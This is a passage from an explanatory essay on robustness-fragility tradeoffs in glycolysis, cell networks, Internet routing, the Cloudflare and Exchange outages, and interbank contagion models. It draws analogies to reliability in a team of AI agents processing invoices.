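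*Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Autocatalytic Pathways* (2017) extends the analysis to pathways with more intermediate reactions and finds that robustness requires a greater sacrifice as the number of reactions grows. The advantage of a longer pathway is that each enzyme can be simpler.

Biologists still disagree about which part of the cell supplies the feedback. *The Critical Role of Adenylate Kinase in Regulating the Glycolysis Rate* argues that production can follow demand only if it falls when ATP rises, as the condition h > a implies. But in the more detailed model of mammalian glycolysis in *F26BP enables control of glycolysis rate independent of energy state*, supply matches demand through mass action, the dependence of reaction rates on concentrations, without specialized inhibition of enzymes. If that is right, h may not burden cells in the way Chandra and colleagues suppose.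 The mathematical link between feedback and oscillation would still apply to any pathway with the structure of their model.

### Bode's integral

The minimum error of 1/3 applies only when h is a constant. A more elaborate controller, such as one that keeps correcting while any error remains, could remove the lasting error. Chandra and colleagues therefore also proved limits that hold for every linear controller acting on the first enzyme. One is that the response to a repeating disturbance, at the worst frequency, is at least q/(k + qg). With k = 3 and q = 1, this is 1/3 when g = 0 and 1/4 when g = 1. Changing the controller can change which frequency is worst, but it cannot bring the response at that frequency below this limit.

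Behind this is a general theorem about feedback. Let S(ω) be the factor by which feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance that repeats at frequency ω. When S is below 1, feedback damps the disturbance, and when S is above 1, feedback amplifies it. Bode's integral formula states that:

**∫ ln|S(ω)| dω ≥ 0**, taken over all frequencies from zero to infinity

Under this limit, damping disturbances at some frequencies requires at least as much amplification, measured in logarithms, at others. If feedback halves disturbances across one band of frequencies, it could, for example, amplify them by 10% across a band about seven times as wide. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down on a waterbed in one place raises the surface somewhere else. A better controller can move the amplification to different frequencies and spread it out so that its peak is lower.

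Autocatalysis makes the tradeoff harsher by forcing most of the amplification below a frequency of about k/q, whereas without it (q = 0) the amplification can spread thinly over very high frequencies. A slow second reaction or a large investment of ATP narrows the range below k/q. The total must also be greater than zero whenever a is positive. In the worked example, feedback must amplify disturbances at some frequency by at least 55% when g = 0, and by at least 37% when g = 1.

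The theorem assumes that the feedback is linear and causal. Linear feedback responds twice as strongly to a disturbance twice as large, and its response to two disturbances together is the sum of its responses to each. Causal feedback cannot react to what has not happened yet. Advance information weakens the limit considerably. Chandra and colleagues mention daily rhythms, which let an organism prepare for nightfall, and sight and hearing, which reveal a disturbance before it arrives.

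Several researchers have used information theory to remove the assumption of linearity. *Stationary and Ergodic Properties of Stochastic Non-Linear Systems Controlled over Communication Channels* (2015) derives a version for nonlinear systems that reduces to Bode's formula in the linear case. *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Fang and Zhu, 2020) proves a bound for any causal controller that keeps the system stable, including one produced by machine learning. In a simple case, independent bell-curve noise disturbs a linear system in which one kind of deviation doubles at each step if left alone. With any such controller, the signal that drives the system then has a standard deviation at least twice that of the noise.

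Even these broader results do not automatically apply to agents that exchange text. The results require a numerical signal, a definite disturbance that enters it, and a system that the controller keeps stable. A message such as "the bank details match" has no frequency, and doubling an error in an invoice does not double the reviewer's response. To calculate S for such a team, someone must first choose a quantity to measure.

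The theory might apply to some quantities, such as the invoice team's backlog. Suppose the orchestrator adds workers whenever the backlog grows, and the existing workers have to stop and brief each newcomer. The correction then uses up the capacity that is scarce, much as the first reaction uses up ATP, so the team could plausibly swing between too few workers and too many. But this would not imply that a team with a steadier backlog is worse at spotting forged letterheads.

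### Living yeast

Chandra and colleagues looked for the predicted behavior in yeast. They grew cells in ethanol, which lowers the levels of some glycolytic enzymes, starved them briefly and then moved them to glucose without oxygen. These conditions correspond to a low k and a high q in the model. Some cells went through a few fluctuations before settling, while cells grown in glucose did not. No cell kept oscillating. In *Live Cell Imaging Reveals pH Oscillations in Saccharomyces cerevisiae During Metabolic Transitions*, Dodd and Kralj (2017) later found sustained oscillations in single yeast cells, and the cells that oscillated budded more slowly than the others. This fits the view that oscillation harms cells, although whatever made those cells oscillate might also have slowed their growth.

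A sudden supply of glucose can cause a more dangerous failure, in which the first half of glycolysis outpaces the second. Intermediates then accumulate, ATP runs low and the cell may die. Yeast has a safeguard, a side pathway through the sugar trehalose that slows the first half during the transition. *Fatal attraction in glycolysis* (v. Heerden, Wortel and colleagues, 2014) reports that 7% of normal cells failed to start glycolysis properly even with this safeguard. Among mutants that lacked it, only about 1 cell in 1,000 could grow on glucose.

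At its peak, the safeguard diverted up to 28% of the incoming glucose. V. Heerden and colleagues speculate that yeast tolerates the 7% loss because keeping the safeguard always fully active would be too wasteful for the other 93% of cells. How the safeguard works is less certain. *A tps1Δ persister-like state in Saccharomyces cerevisiae is regulated by MKT1* confirms that a small fraction of the mutants survive, but it disputes the part of the explanation that says the side pathway helps by releasing phosphate, because adding phosphate did not rescue the mutants.

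The mutants show how much depends on one safeguard, but they cannot show that evolution for efficiency made the cells fragile. Testing that requires comparing cells before and after they adapt, which Janulevicius and van Doorn (2021) did by simulation in *Selection for rapid uptake of scarce or fluctuating resource*. They let populations of model yeast cells evolve at different constant levels of glucose and then exposed them to other levels. Cells that evolved with little glucose put more of their enzyme into the first half of the pathway, which captures glucose, and less into the second. They did well at the level where they had evolved but became unbalanced when glucose was plentiful, so in this simulation the optimization did cause sensitivity to an unplanned hazard.

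The result depended on the resources needed to make the enzymes. When enzymes for the second half took far fewer resources to make than those for the first, the cells evolved enough of both and stayed balanced at every glucose level. Imbalance could also be an advantage. When glucose came and went in a 40-minute cycle, unbalanced cells outcompeted balanced ones because they stored intermediates while glucose was available and lived on them when it ran out. Balanced cells did better in a 200-minute cycle. Imbalance may therefore suit the conditions in which yeast evolved, even though it looks like a weakness in a laboratory with constant, plentiful glucose.

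### A test of HOT on the cell cycle

Nayak, Salim and colleagues (2008), in *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance Reveals Fragile Cell-Cycle Mechanisms*, tested HOT on the cell cycle, the steps by which a cell copies its DNA and divides. They used three published models, which cover the checkpoint before a cell copies its DNA, the checkpoint before it divides, and the whole cycle. They reasoned that if the cell cycle is a HOT system, a limited set of mechanisms should be fragile, and these should turn up often in cancers and among the targets of cancer drugs.

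For each model they generated hundreds of random versions, in most runs by changing every parameter up to tenfold in either direction. They calculated how strongly the model's behavior responded to each parameter, ranked the parameters, and counted how many of the top-ranked ones accounted for 95% of the total sensitivity. The count was 29 of 44 for the first checkpoint, 13 of 40 for the second and 57 of 74 for the whole cycle. If every parameter mattered equally, the counts would have been 42, 38 and 71. Sensitivity was clearly concentrated at the second checkpoint and only moderately so in the other two models. Using a different numerical method or a different size of random change barely affected the rankings.

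Many of the most sensitive mechanisms involved proteins that drug developers were already targeting, such as CDC25 and the complex of cyclin E and CDK2. Nayak and colleagues concluded that the cell cycle is a HOT system, but called the comparison with the literature "anecdotal". Drug developers tend to choose proteins that biologists already consider central, and the same proteins are likely to be prominent in models. Some evidence also suggests that CDK2 is not a fragile point, since mice without it are born healthy, perhaps because other proteins take over its role.

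The larger problem is that the study doesn't compare its three models with random networks or with networks that never went through natural selection. Those networks might also concentrate their sensitivity in a minority of parameters. The study therefore identifies likely weak points in the models but doesn't show that optimization caused them.

### Responsive networks are fragile networks

*Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proved a tradeoff between performance and robustness for a broad class of systems, networks with linear dynamics. Each node has a numerical state that changes in proportion to the states of its neighbors, and some nodes, called drivers, also receive signals from outside. The paper measures fragility as 1/r, where r is the size of the smallest change in link strengths that makes the network unstable. It measures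 performance as responsiveness, which is roughly how large and lasting an effect outside signals have on the network.

A single node shows why the two are connected. Suppose its state fades at rate r after each push. If r is small, a push has a lasting effect, so the node is responsive. But a change of only r in the strength of its link to itself is enough to stop the fading, and anything more makes the state grow without limit. For a network of n nodes with n_c drivers and equally strong links in both directions, the general result is:

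**responsiveness ≤ (n_c/n) × 1/(2r)**

With 20 drivers among 100 nodes, responsiveness is at most 0.1/r, so doubling the maximum requires halving r. If the network grows but the number of drivers doesn't, the network must become less responsive or more fragile. One-way links loosen the bound, but the tradeoff remains as long as the imbalance between the two directions is limited.

Pasqualetti and colleagues also checked simplified models of real systems. As an algorithm adjusted the interactions between species in 40-node ecological networks to increase their total abundance, the networks became more responsive and more fragile. In networks of 100 model neurons, a different algorithm made an initially unstable network more robust but less responsive. In a line of 101 vehicles, fragility and responsiveness increased with speed.

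The ecological example is the most relevant to agent teams, because the algorithm did not optimize for fragility. But the theorem covers only linear networks and nonlinear ones near equilibrium. It also gives only an upper bound, so a network can be fragile without being responsive. Responsiveness also differs from accuracy, because a responsive network reacts strongly to noise as well as to useful signals. A good invoice team should ignore much of what it receives.

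### Robustness where the cell needs it

None of these limits fixes the total amount of fragility in a cell, and evolution seems to have some freedom in where that fragility lies. Klosik, Grimbs and colleagues (2017), in *The interdependent network of gene regulation and metabolism is robust*, built a map of the bacterium *E. coli* with 10,383 nodes and 24,150 directed links. It covers genes that regulate one another, metabolic reactions, and the proteins that connect the two. They switched off a small share of the nodes in one part and tracked how the damage spread. A node failed if it lost any input it strictly required, or all of several interchangeable ones.

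Small disturbances in metabolism mostly stayed there, while small disturbances in gene regulation usually spread through the whole system. Klosik and colleagues see this as useful. Metabolism is in direct contact with a constantly changing environment, so it has to absorb small shocks. Gene regulation has to be sensitive so that the cell can change its behavior.

They then randomly rewired the map in four ways, keeping the number of links into and out of each node the same. The real network withstood damage much better than any of the rewired ones, which suggests that a good arrangement can add robustness without adding links. The contrast between metabolism and gene regulation weakened but mostly remained after the rewiring, so it may depend more on the general layout than on the exact wiring. The simulation ignores how quickly or strongly real molecules react, and Klosik and colleagues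 question how well it can predict whether a cell still functions.

A second study tested the congruence hypothesis, which holds that organisms that evolve to live in many environments become resistant to harmful mutations as a by-product. In *Environmental flexibility does not explain metabolic robustness*, Libiseller-Egger, Coltman and colleagues (2020) examined 489 computer models of metabolism, 459 for bacteria and 30 for fungi. For each model, they counted the carbon sources, such as sugars, on which the organism could grow. They also calculated the probability that random mutations would stop its growth, assuming that each reaction had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being knocked out.

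Within each group of related organisms, the probability of failure did not correlate with the number of usable carbon sources. Most of the *E. coli* models had a failure probability of almost exactly 2.87%, although their usable carbon sources ranged from 167 to 186. Nearly all of the risk came from reactions whose loss is fatal on its own, many of them in amino acid synthesis. An extra carbon source added about three reactions, mostly to bring it into the cell, and left these essential reactions unchanged.

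The models leave out regulation, so they cannot reveal weaknesses like the oscillations in glycolysis. Within those limits, the result contradicts the congruence hypothesis and does not support a simple tradeoff either. The more flexible organisms were not easier to kill, which they should have been if flexibility reduced resistance to mutations.

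## The Internet: robust to lost routers, fragile to hijacked ones

Klosik and colleagues tested their map of *E. coli* by switching off nodes and tracking the damage. Physicists had earlier run a similar test on a map of the Internet and concluded that an attack on a few key nodes could break it apart. Engineers replied that the physicists had misunderstood how the Internet is built, and that its real weakness lies in components that keep running but send the wrong messages.

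### The claim about hubs

*Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compares two model networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, links join nodes at random, so most nodes have about four links. The other grows one node at a time, and each new node is more likely to connect to nodes that already have many links. This produces a few hubs with many links, while most nodes have few. The number of links per node follows a power law, so physicists call this network scale-free.

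The researchers removed nodes at random to imitate breakdowns, or the most connected nodes first to imitate an attack. They tracked the network's diameter, which they defined as the average length of the shortest path between two nodes, and noted when the network broke into small fragments. They repeated the test on a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes and 12,200 links.

| Network | Random losses | Attack on the most connected nodes |
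|---|---|---|
| Random model | Diameter rises steadily, and the network breaks up at about 28% | About the same |
| Scale-free model | Diameter unchanged at 5%, and nodes drop off one by one | Diameter doubles at 5%, and the network breaks up at about 18% |
| Internet map | Diameter unchanged at 2.5% | Diameter more than triples at 2.5%, and the network breaks up at about 3% |

At the time, about 0.33% of Internet routers were down, so the network seemed very safe from breakdowns. But an attacker who removed about 190 well-chosen nodes could apparently break it up.

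The two model networks have equal resources, so the comparison shows a tradeoff between tolerating breakdowns and tolerating attacks. However, the hubs came from a growth rule, and nobody had tuned either network for performance. Physics World's *Strength is weakness on the Internet* quotes Barabási calling the subject "fundamentally a physics problem, since it involves randomness and self-organization".

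### Four networks with the same list of links

Doyle and colleagues objected that this approach ignores what routers can do and what links cost. A router can process only a limited amount of data per second. If the limit is 100 gigabits, the router can serve ten links at 10 gigabits each or a thousand at 0.1. Long-distance links are expensive, so operators gather traffic from many slow local connections and send it over a few fast long ones. Routers with many links are therefore at the edge of the network, and routers in the core have few. For example, in Abilene, the backbone of an American academic network, fast links joined routers in 11 cities in a sparse mesh without hubs.

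Doyle and colleagues built four toy networks with the same degree sequence (the list of how many links each node has) to separate the effect of a network's arrangement from the effect of its hubs.

| Network | Arrangement | Hub score S | Maximum traffic (bits per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFnet | Hubs in the core, linked to one another | 1.00 | 4.89 × 10⁹ |
| RNDnet | Random growth that favors well-connected nodes | 0.61 | Low |
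| BADnet | Nodes strung along a chain | 0.33 | Low |
| HOTnet | A core like Abilene's, with well-connected routers at the edge | 0.34 | 5.76 × 10¹¹ |

To calculate S, one multiplies the link counts at the two ends of each connection, adds the products, and divides by the largest total the degree sequence allows. A high score means hubs connect to other hubs. Random growth almost always produces a high score, so it would practically never produce HOTnet.

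HOTnet carries about 118 times as much traffic as SFnet. In the model, each end user i has a bandwidth demand xᵢ, and the traffic between users i and j is ρxᵢxⱼ, where ρ is the same for every pair. The network's performance P is the largest total traffic that keeps every router within its limit:

P = max over ρ of Σ ρxᵢxⱼ

All flows grow together as ρ rises, so the first router to reach its limit stops the growth everywhere. In SFnet, the hubs reach their limits while most other routers are nearly idle. HOTnet spreads the load so that its core routers run close to capacity.

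### Deleting the worst routers one after another

Doyle and colleagues then deleted 20 routers, about 20% of the total, one at a time, always choosing the remaining router whose loss would do the most damage. After each deletion they rerouted the traffic and calculated how much of the original amount the surviving routers could carry within their limits.

As Albert and colleagues would have predicted, SFnet coped with the loss of ordinary routers but was fragile to the loss of hubs. HOTnet tolerated both kinds of loss. Losing a router with many links cut off only the low-bandwidth users attached to it. HOTnet also withstood the removal of its most important routers, which were in the core and had few links.

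HOTnet was the fastest of the four networks and tolerated the worst node deletions, although its designers had not aimed for redundancy. Engineering it for performance therefore did not make it fragile to losing nodes. Real operators add duplicate backbones and spare capacity, so Internet users rarely notice when a core router fails.

HOTnet was sensitive to rewiring. When Doyle and colleagues swapped the ends of randomly chosen pairs of links, leaving each router with the same number of links as before, HOTnet's performance soon became poor. The same swaps improved SFnet only slightly. Carlson and Doyle had proposed that a radical response to small rearrangements is a sign of highly optimized tolerance, and HOTnet responded that way. But rewiring mostly removed an advantage that the random networks never had, so the large drop in performance isn't clear evidence that HOTnet ended up worse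 than they were.

The four toy networks show that a network whose link counts follow a power law need not have a fatal weakness at its hubs. Four examples are too few to establish that performance and tolerance of losses generally go together. HOTnet was also a sensible design, but nobody had proved it optimal.

The two groups also studied the Internet at different levels. Each node on Albert and colleagues' map was an autonomous system, a whole network controlled by one organization, such as an Internet provider. Deleting a node therefore means shutting down every router the organization owns, which Doyle and colleagues did not test. Albert and colleagues measured whether a path existed and how long it was, but not how much traffic it could carry. The reply is convincing about individual routers but less so about entire providers.

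### Why a silent router is easier to handle than a misleading one

Doyle and colleagues attribute the Internet's robustness mainly to its protocols, the shared rules by which components exchange messages and respond to trouble. These protocols tolerate the loss of any component. When a router fails by shutting down, its neighbors stop receiving its messages and send traffic another way.

This works only because routers act on one another's messages. A router that keeps running but sends false messages can therefore misdirect traffic through the same mechanism that normally routes around damage. In their summary, Doyle and colleagues rate the real Internet as robust to attacks on its nodes and list its fragility as "Hijack network". They support the claim of fragility with familiar examples, such as worms, spam and denial-of-service attacks, not with an experiment.

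A small accident at Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects traffic for many websites, shows the mechanism. *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026* (Herdes and Strickx, 2026) describes how an automated update removed a condition from the rules on a router in Miami. The remaining rules were too permissive, and the router began advertising routes to other companies' addresses, including Meta's. Neighboring networks sent it traffic for those addresses, as the protocol requires. For 25 minutes the extra traffic congested Cloudflare's link between Miami and Atlanta, and at the peak the router discarded about 12 gigabits per second. The accident affected only addresses in the newer IPv6 format. If the router had crashed instead, its neighbors would have used other routes.

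### How Cloudflare sent a bad file to every machine

A much larger Cloudflare outage, on November 18, 2025, began with a faulty file and spread through a distribution system that was working normally. According to Cloudflare (2025), the company scores each request to a website by how likely it is to come from a bot. The scoring model depends on a file of about 60 features, traits of a request that help identify bots. Attackers change their tactics quickly, so Cloudflare generates a new file every five minutes and sends it to its entire network.

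At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database, and the query that generates the file began to return duplicate rows. The file grew beyond the software's limit of 200 features. The distribution system delivered the bad file as quickly as good ones. The oversized file crashed the newest version of the traffic software, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages.

Cloudflare's outage began at about 11:20 and stopped most of its core traffic. Core traffic had mostly recovered by 14:30, and all systems were back to normal by 17:06. The company called the outage its worst since 2019.

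The fault was hard to diagnose because it came and went. The engineers were updating the database in stages, so at first only some of the new files were bad, and the network could recover or fail again every five minutes. The team initially suspected an attack.

The older version of the traffic software failed on, meaning it kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also blocked many real visitors. This did less damage than the crash, because customers who didn't use the scores saw no effect. Engineers even switched some internal services to an older version to reduce the impact of the outage. The harm a component does by failing on therefore depends on who relies on its wrong output.

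To end the outage, the engineers stopped generating new files, put an earlier good file into the queue of the same distribution system that had spread the fault, and restarted the software.

Part of this outage looks like a real tradeoff. Rapid distribution protected customers against new bots, an expected hazard, but it also exposed every machine to a bad file before anyone could react. The limit on features was also there for performance, because it let the software reserve memory in advance. But the software crashed because it did not handle the error caused by an oversized file. Handling that error would probably have barely slowed the software, so this part was closer to what Alderson and Doyle call gratuitous fragility. Cloudflare planned to check its own configuration files as strictly as files from users, and to add more switches for turning off a feature everywhere at once.

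The company also began a program called "Code Orange: Fail Small" to make changes to its network more gradual. One of the program's own changes caused another outage. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, trace it to a new automated clean-up task that was supposed to request a list of customers' address blocks due for deletion. Because of a bug in the request, the task received a list of all customers' address blocks and began deleting them. It withdrew about 1,100, or 25% of the total, and full recovery took 6 hours and 7 minutes. Because the task worked through the list gradually, an engineer had time to shut it down after 50 minutes, before it withdrew the rest.

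### When crashes spread too

Tolerance of components that fail by shutting down also has limits. On November 12, 2026, most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, lost access to their mailboxes. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a hidden defect in the gateway servers that connect users to the service. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Microsoft Teams had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its daily peak. The servers should have handled this combination, which was within normal operating limits, but the defect caused some to stop responding.

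The service automatically redirected traffic from the failed servers to the others. That is the right response when one server has a fault the others don't share. Here the remaining servers had the same defect, and the extra load made them more likely to fail in the same way. More than 80% of the servers eventually became unresponsive. Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026) found that Exchange traffic had fallen by 84% within an hour. It also quotes a Microsoft executive admitting that the partitions between regions, which should have contained the failure, did not.

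Recovery was slow because users' devices kept trying to reconnect, and the waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as soon as they returned. The disruption lasted just under 24 hours, according to the official times from Microsoft's final report cited in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. CircleID's *How Microsoft's Exchange Outage Cascaded Across the Globe* notes that Microsoft's network remained reachable throughout, so Internet routing did not cause the outage.

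Doyle and colleagues' deletion test could not have revealed this kind of failure, because a router at its limit in their model still carries as much traffic as it can, whereas an overloaded Exchange server stopped responding. A system can route around a crash only if the surviving components can handle the extra load and do not share the fault that caused the crash.

### What carries over to a team of agents

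The orchestrator of the invoice team can replace a crashed worker, much as routers send traffic around a neighbor that stops responding. The main exception, which resembles the Exchange outage, is a crash caused by something in the invoice itself. The next worker may then crash too, and each new attempt takes another worker out of service.

Suppose instead that a worker keeps running but miscopies the supplier's account number. Its message has the same format as a correct one and arrives through the same channel, so the orchestrator drafts a payment to the wrong account. Spare workers do not help, because nothing prompts the orchestrator to use them. The developers cannot close the channel either, because the team needs it to divide the work. They can have another agent check the number against an independent record, but this adds time and cost to every invoice.

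The analogy between routers and agents is imperfect. Routing messages have a fixed form, so operators can write exact rules for rejecting bad ones. Herdes and Strickx describe a proposed system that would let networks automatically refuse routes with implausible paths. No equally exact rule could cover every message that agents write in ordinary language. But an agent can sometimes recognize that a message makes no sense, whereas a router only applies its rules. Measuring how often a team of agents catches such errors requires experiments with deliberately faulty agents.

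HOTnet's tolerance of lost routers may not carry over to agents either. An orchestrator is a hub, like those in SFnet. If it crashes, the other agents may have no alternative route, and the team stops unless the developers have provided a backup orchestrator. An agent team whose developers chose a hub for convenience could therefore have the weakness that Albert and colleagues wrongly attributed to the Internet's routers.

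## Bank networks: links that absorb small losses and spread large ones

In the Exchange outage, healthy servers took on the traffic of failed ones and then failed themselves. Banks that lend to one another share losses in a similar way. Sharing protects them when the loss is small compared with their capital, but the same loans spread a larger loss to banks that had no part in causing it. *Rethinking the financial network* (Haldane, 2009) suggests that dense financial networks are robust yet fragile for this reason. Two models make the idea precise.

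### How a loan passes on a loss

A bank's capital is the difference between what it owns and what it owes. Suppose a bank has assets of 100, including 20 in loans to other banks, and owes 96, so its capital is 4. If it has lent all 20 to one bank and that bank fails without repaying anything, the lender fails too, and its creditors lose money in turn. If it has instead lent 2 to each of ten banks, one such failure costs it 2, and it survives.

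In general, a bank with interbank loans A, capital K and j equal borrowers cannot survive the failure of a single borrower if:

A/j > K

With the figures above, if one borrower fails, a bank with four borrowers loses 5 and fails, while a bank with eight loses 2.5 and survives. If two of the eight borrowers fail, the second bank also loses 5 and fails. Spreading loans therefore protects a bank against a single failure but exposes it to more borrowers whose failures can add up.

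### Rarer crises that reach every bank

In *Contagion in Financial Networks*, Gai and Kapadia (2008) applied this rule to a network of 1,000 banks, each with the balance sheet above. They drew the loans at random and varied the average number of borrowers per bank. For each average, they generated 1,000 networks, and in each network they wiped out one random bank's outside investments, as a large fraud might. They counted a crisis when more than 5% of the banks failed.

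A cascade keeps growing if each vulnerable bank that fails brings down, on average, more than one other vulnerable bank. Large crises occur only at intermediate densities, because a failed bank in a very sparse network has too few lenders to sustain a cascade, and almost every bank in a very dense network can survive a single default.

When banks had three or four borrowers on average, about 80% of the initial failures led to a crisis. With more than eight, no more than 5 in 1,000 did, but each of those crises brought down every bank. Near the upper limit, few banks are vulnerable to a single default, so a cascade rarely starts. If one does start, the vulnerable banks fail first, and banks that could have survived one default then face several at once.

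Averaging makes this danger look small. Five total collapses in 1,000 trials amount to about five failed banks per trial, or 0.5% of the system. A long run without a collapse can also be misleading, because if one shock in 200 causes a collapse, there is a 37% chance that 200 shocks in a row will cause none. Gai and Kapadia (2010) add in a later version that the system's resilience before 2007 was not a reliable guide to its future robustness.

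Crises in the model were at least 160 times rarer with more than eight borrowers per bank than with three or four. The damage per crisis could not grow nearly as much, because crises in the sparser networks already brought down most banks, so the model does not show that dense lending is worse overall. But a dense network can become dangerous even if its links stay the same. A recession that reduces every bank's capital makes more banks vulnerable to a single default, and at critical levels of capital the risk rises very quickly.

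The main pattern held when Gai and Kapadia let creditors recover some of their money, although crises became less likely. When they added forced sales that depressed asset prices, crises spread more widely and could occur in denser networks. *Heterogeneity, correlations and financial contagion* (2011) repeats the basic simulation with the same result, but finds that scale-free networks, which have a few highly connected banks, seem more resilient. According to *Resilience to Contagion in Financial Networks* (2011), networks with the same average number of links can amplify a shock very differently.

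Gai and Kapadia cite simulations using real lending data that found limited scope for contagion from a single bank's failure in the United States and Britain, and somewhat more in Germany and the Netherlands. In their own model, most shocks to a dense system do little harm, so a few harmless simulated failures cannot rule out a rare collapse.

### Where sharing turns into spreading

Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, proved that the best network for small losses is among the worst for large ones. Their basic result rests on these assumptions:

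- There are n banks. Each lends a total of y to other banks and borrows the same total from them, so only the pattern of loans differs between networks.
- Each bank also owes v to depositors and other outside creditors, whom it must pay first.
- A bank's investments normally return a, which is more than v. One bank suffers a loss of ε, which is larger than its spare funds of a − v.
- Banks cannot raise cash by selling their long-term investments early.

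If the interbank loans are large enough to transmit the loss, the threshold is:

**ε\* = n(a − v)**

When a loss is smaller than the total of all the banks' spare funds, the most stable network is the complete one, in which every bank lends equally to every other. The least stable is a ring, in which each bank lends only to the next. When the loss is larger than that total, every bank in the complete network fails, which makes it as bad as the ring. A network made up of groups with few or no loans between them is then more stable than either.

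For example, suppose four banks each have investments worth $100 million and owe their depositors $90 million. Each has also lent $60 million to other banks and borrowed $60 million from them. Each bank's capital is therefore $10 million, and the threshold is $40 million. The table shows what happens when one bank loses $35 million or $60 million, with a row for banks that don't lend to one another.

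| Pattern of loans | Banks that fail after a $35 million loss | Loss to depositors | Banks that fail after a $60 million loss | Loss to depositors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete network | 1 | None | 4 | $20 million |
| Two separate pairs | 2 | $15 million | 2 | $40 million |
| Ring | 3 | None | 4 | $20 million |
| No interbank loans | 1 | $25 million | 1 | $50 million |

In the complete network, the smaller loss uses up the first bank's capital and leaves it $25 million short. Its three lenders lose about $8.3 million each, which their capital can cover. In the pairs, the first bank's only partner bears the whole shortfall and fails. With the larger loss, the shortfall is $50 million. Each lender in the complete network then loses about $16.7 million, more than its capital can cover, so all four banks fail. In the pairs, again only two banks fail, because no loans connect one pair to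 the other.

Splitting the banks into pairs saves two of them, partly at the depositors' expense. Acemoglu and colleagues describe two "shock absorbers": the spare funds of healthy banks and the claims of outside creditors, such as depositors. The complete network makes full use of the spare funds, while separate groups leave more of the loss to outside creditors. Acemoglu and colleagues judge networks by the number of failures because each failure destroys the future return on a bank's investments, whereas a depositor's loss only changes who bears the cost.

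If only these two losses can occur, the complete network has fewer failures on average than the pairs as long as less than a third of the losses are large. *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2020) makes the more general point that the best network depends on the distribution of shocks, and that having no links is best if large shocks are likely. Banks lend to one another anyway because the loans help them through individual cash shortages, a benefit the four-bank example leaves out.

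If p banks take losses at once, each can lose only n(a − v)/p before the complete network collapses. Two simultaneous losses of $35 million would bring down all four banks, although the network could survive either loss alone. A shock that hits several banks, such as a fall in house prices, is therefore more dangerous than the size of each bank's loss suggests.

In simulations, *Contingent Convertible Bonds in Financial Networks* (2020) also finds a jump to system-wide failure in the complete network. But the sudden switch at the threshold depends partly on the assumptions. Acemoglu and colleagues show that if banks can sell part of their investments early for a reasonable price, there is an intermediate range in which the complete network does better than the ring but can do worse than separate groups.

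### What regulators charge for systemic risk

Since 2011, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, has published a list of banks whose failure would endanger that system. These banks must hold extra capital, called a surcharge, set as a percentage of their risk-weighted assets. For a bank with $1 trillion of these assets, each percentage point adds $10 billion. The surcharge gives banks an incentive to reduce systemic risk, because a bank can lower it by becoming less important to the system.

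To set the surcharge, regulators score each bank on 13 indicators in five categories: size, links to other financial institutions, how hard its services would be to replace, complexity, and cross-border activity. They compare the bank's figure for each indicator with the global total, and a weighted average of these comparisons places the bank in one of five levels. The Basel Committee (2025), which designed the method, publishes both the banks' figures and the global totals.

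The 2026 list came out on November 25. According to 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), a report from a Chinese business news service, it contains 29 banks:

| Level | Extra capital | Banks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 16 |
| 2 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 3 | 2.0% | 5 |
| 4 | 2.5% | 1 (JPMorgan Chase) |
| 5 | 3.5% | None |

A bank's surcharge changes when its business changes, but with a delay. Walker (2026) reports in *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief* that BNP Paribas's surcharge rose to 2% this year and the Japanese bank MUFG's fell to 1%. The previous year's list, the FSB's *2025 List of Global Systemically Important Banks (G-SIBs)* (2025), used data from the end of 2024, which were almost a year old when the list appeared.

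Regulators also disagree about how large the surcharge should be. Migliorato's *JP Morgan attracts bigger add-on from Fed's G-Sib scoring* (2025) reports that the Federal Reserve's own method gave JPMorgan Chase twice the international surcharge in 2025. Walker's *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* (2026) reports that six American banks now face higher surcharges under the domestic rules than under the international ones, and that proposed reforms could narrow the gap. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve expects to finalize its new rules soon.

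The American method takes into account how much a bank relies on short-term borrowing from financial markets, which can disappear in a crisis. The proposal would stop measuring that borrowing relative to risk-weighted assets. *Clash of titans* (Volkova, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley support the change, while JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America have raised concerns about it.

The models give some reason to expect surcharges to work. In Gai and Kapadia's simulations, more capital made crises less likely and confined them to a narrower range of networks. In the complete four-bank network, an extra $6 million of capital at every bank, or $24 million in total, would raise the threshold to $64 million, so a $60 million loss would cause only one failure. The same $24 million would work equally well if the bank that suffers the loss held all of it, but three banks would still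 fail if one of the other banks held it. This supports putting extra capital in the banks whose failure would do the most damage, as the surcharge is meant to do.

It is harder to tell whether surcharges have worked in practice. Large crises are rare, and the same banks had to meet a separate requirement for total loss-absorbing capacity, which includes debt that can absorb losses when a bank fails. A decade without a large crisis could be due to either rule, to other reforms or to luck.

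The score may also miss part of the risk. In the example, banks in the complete network, the pairs and the ring all lend and borrow $60 million, so an indicator based on totals would treat the three networks alike. Acemoglu and colleagues propose a measure that depends on who lends to whom. Their "harmonic distance" from bank i to bank j is:

mᵢⱼ = 1 + Σ (yᵢₖ/y) mₖⱼ, summed over every bank k other than j

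Here yᵢₖ is the amount bank i has lent to bank k, and the distance from a bank to itself is zero. If bank j suffers a large enough loss, every bank within a certain distance of it fails. In the complete four-bank network, any two banks are a distance of 3 apart. In the pairs, partners are a distance of 1 apart, and the distance between the pairs is infinite. The most important bank by this measure is the one closest to all the others, which need not be the largest.

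### Fragility without an optimizer

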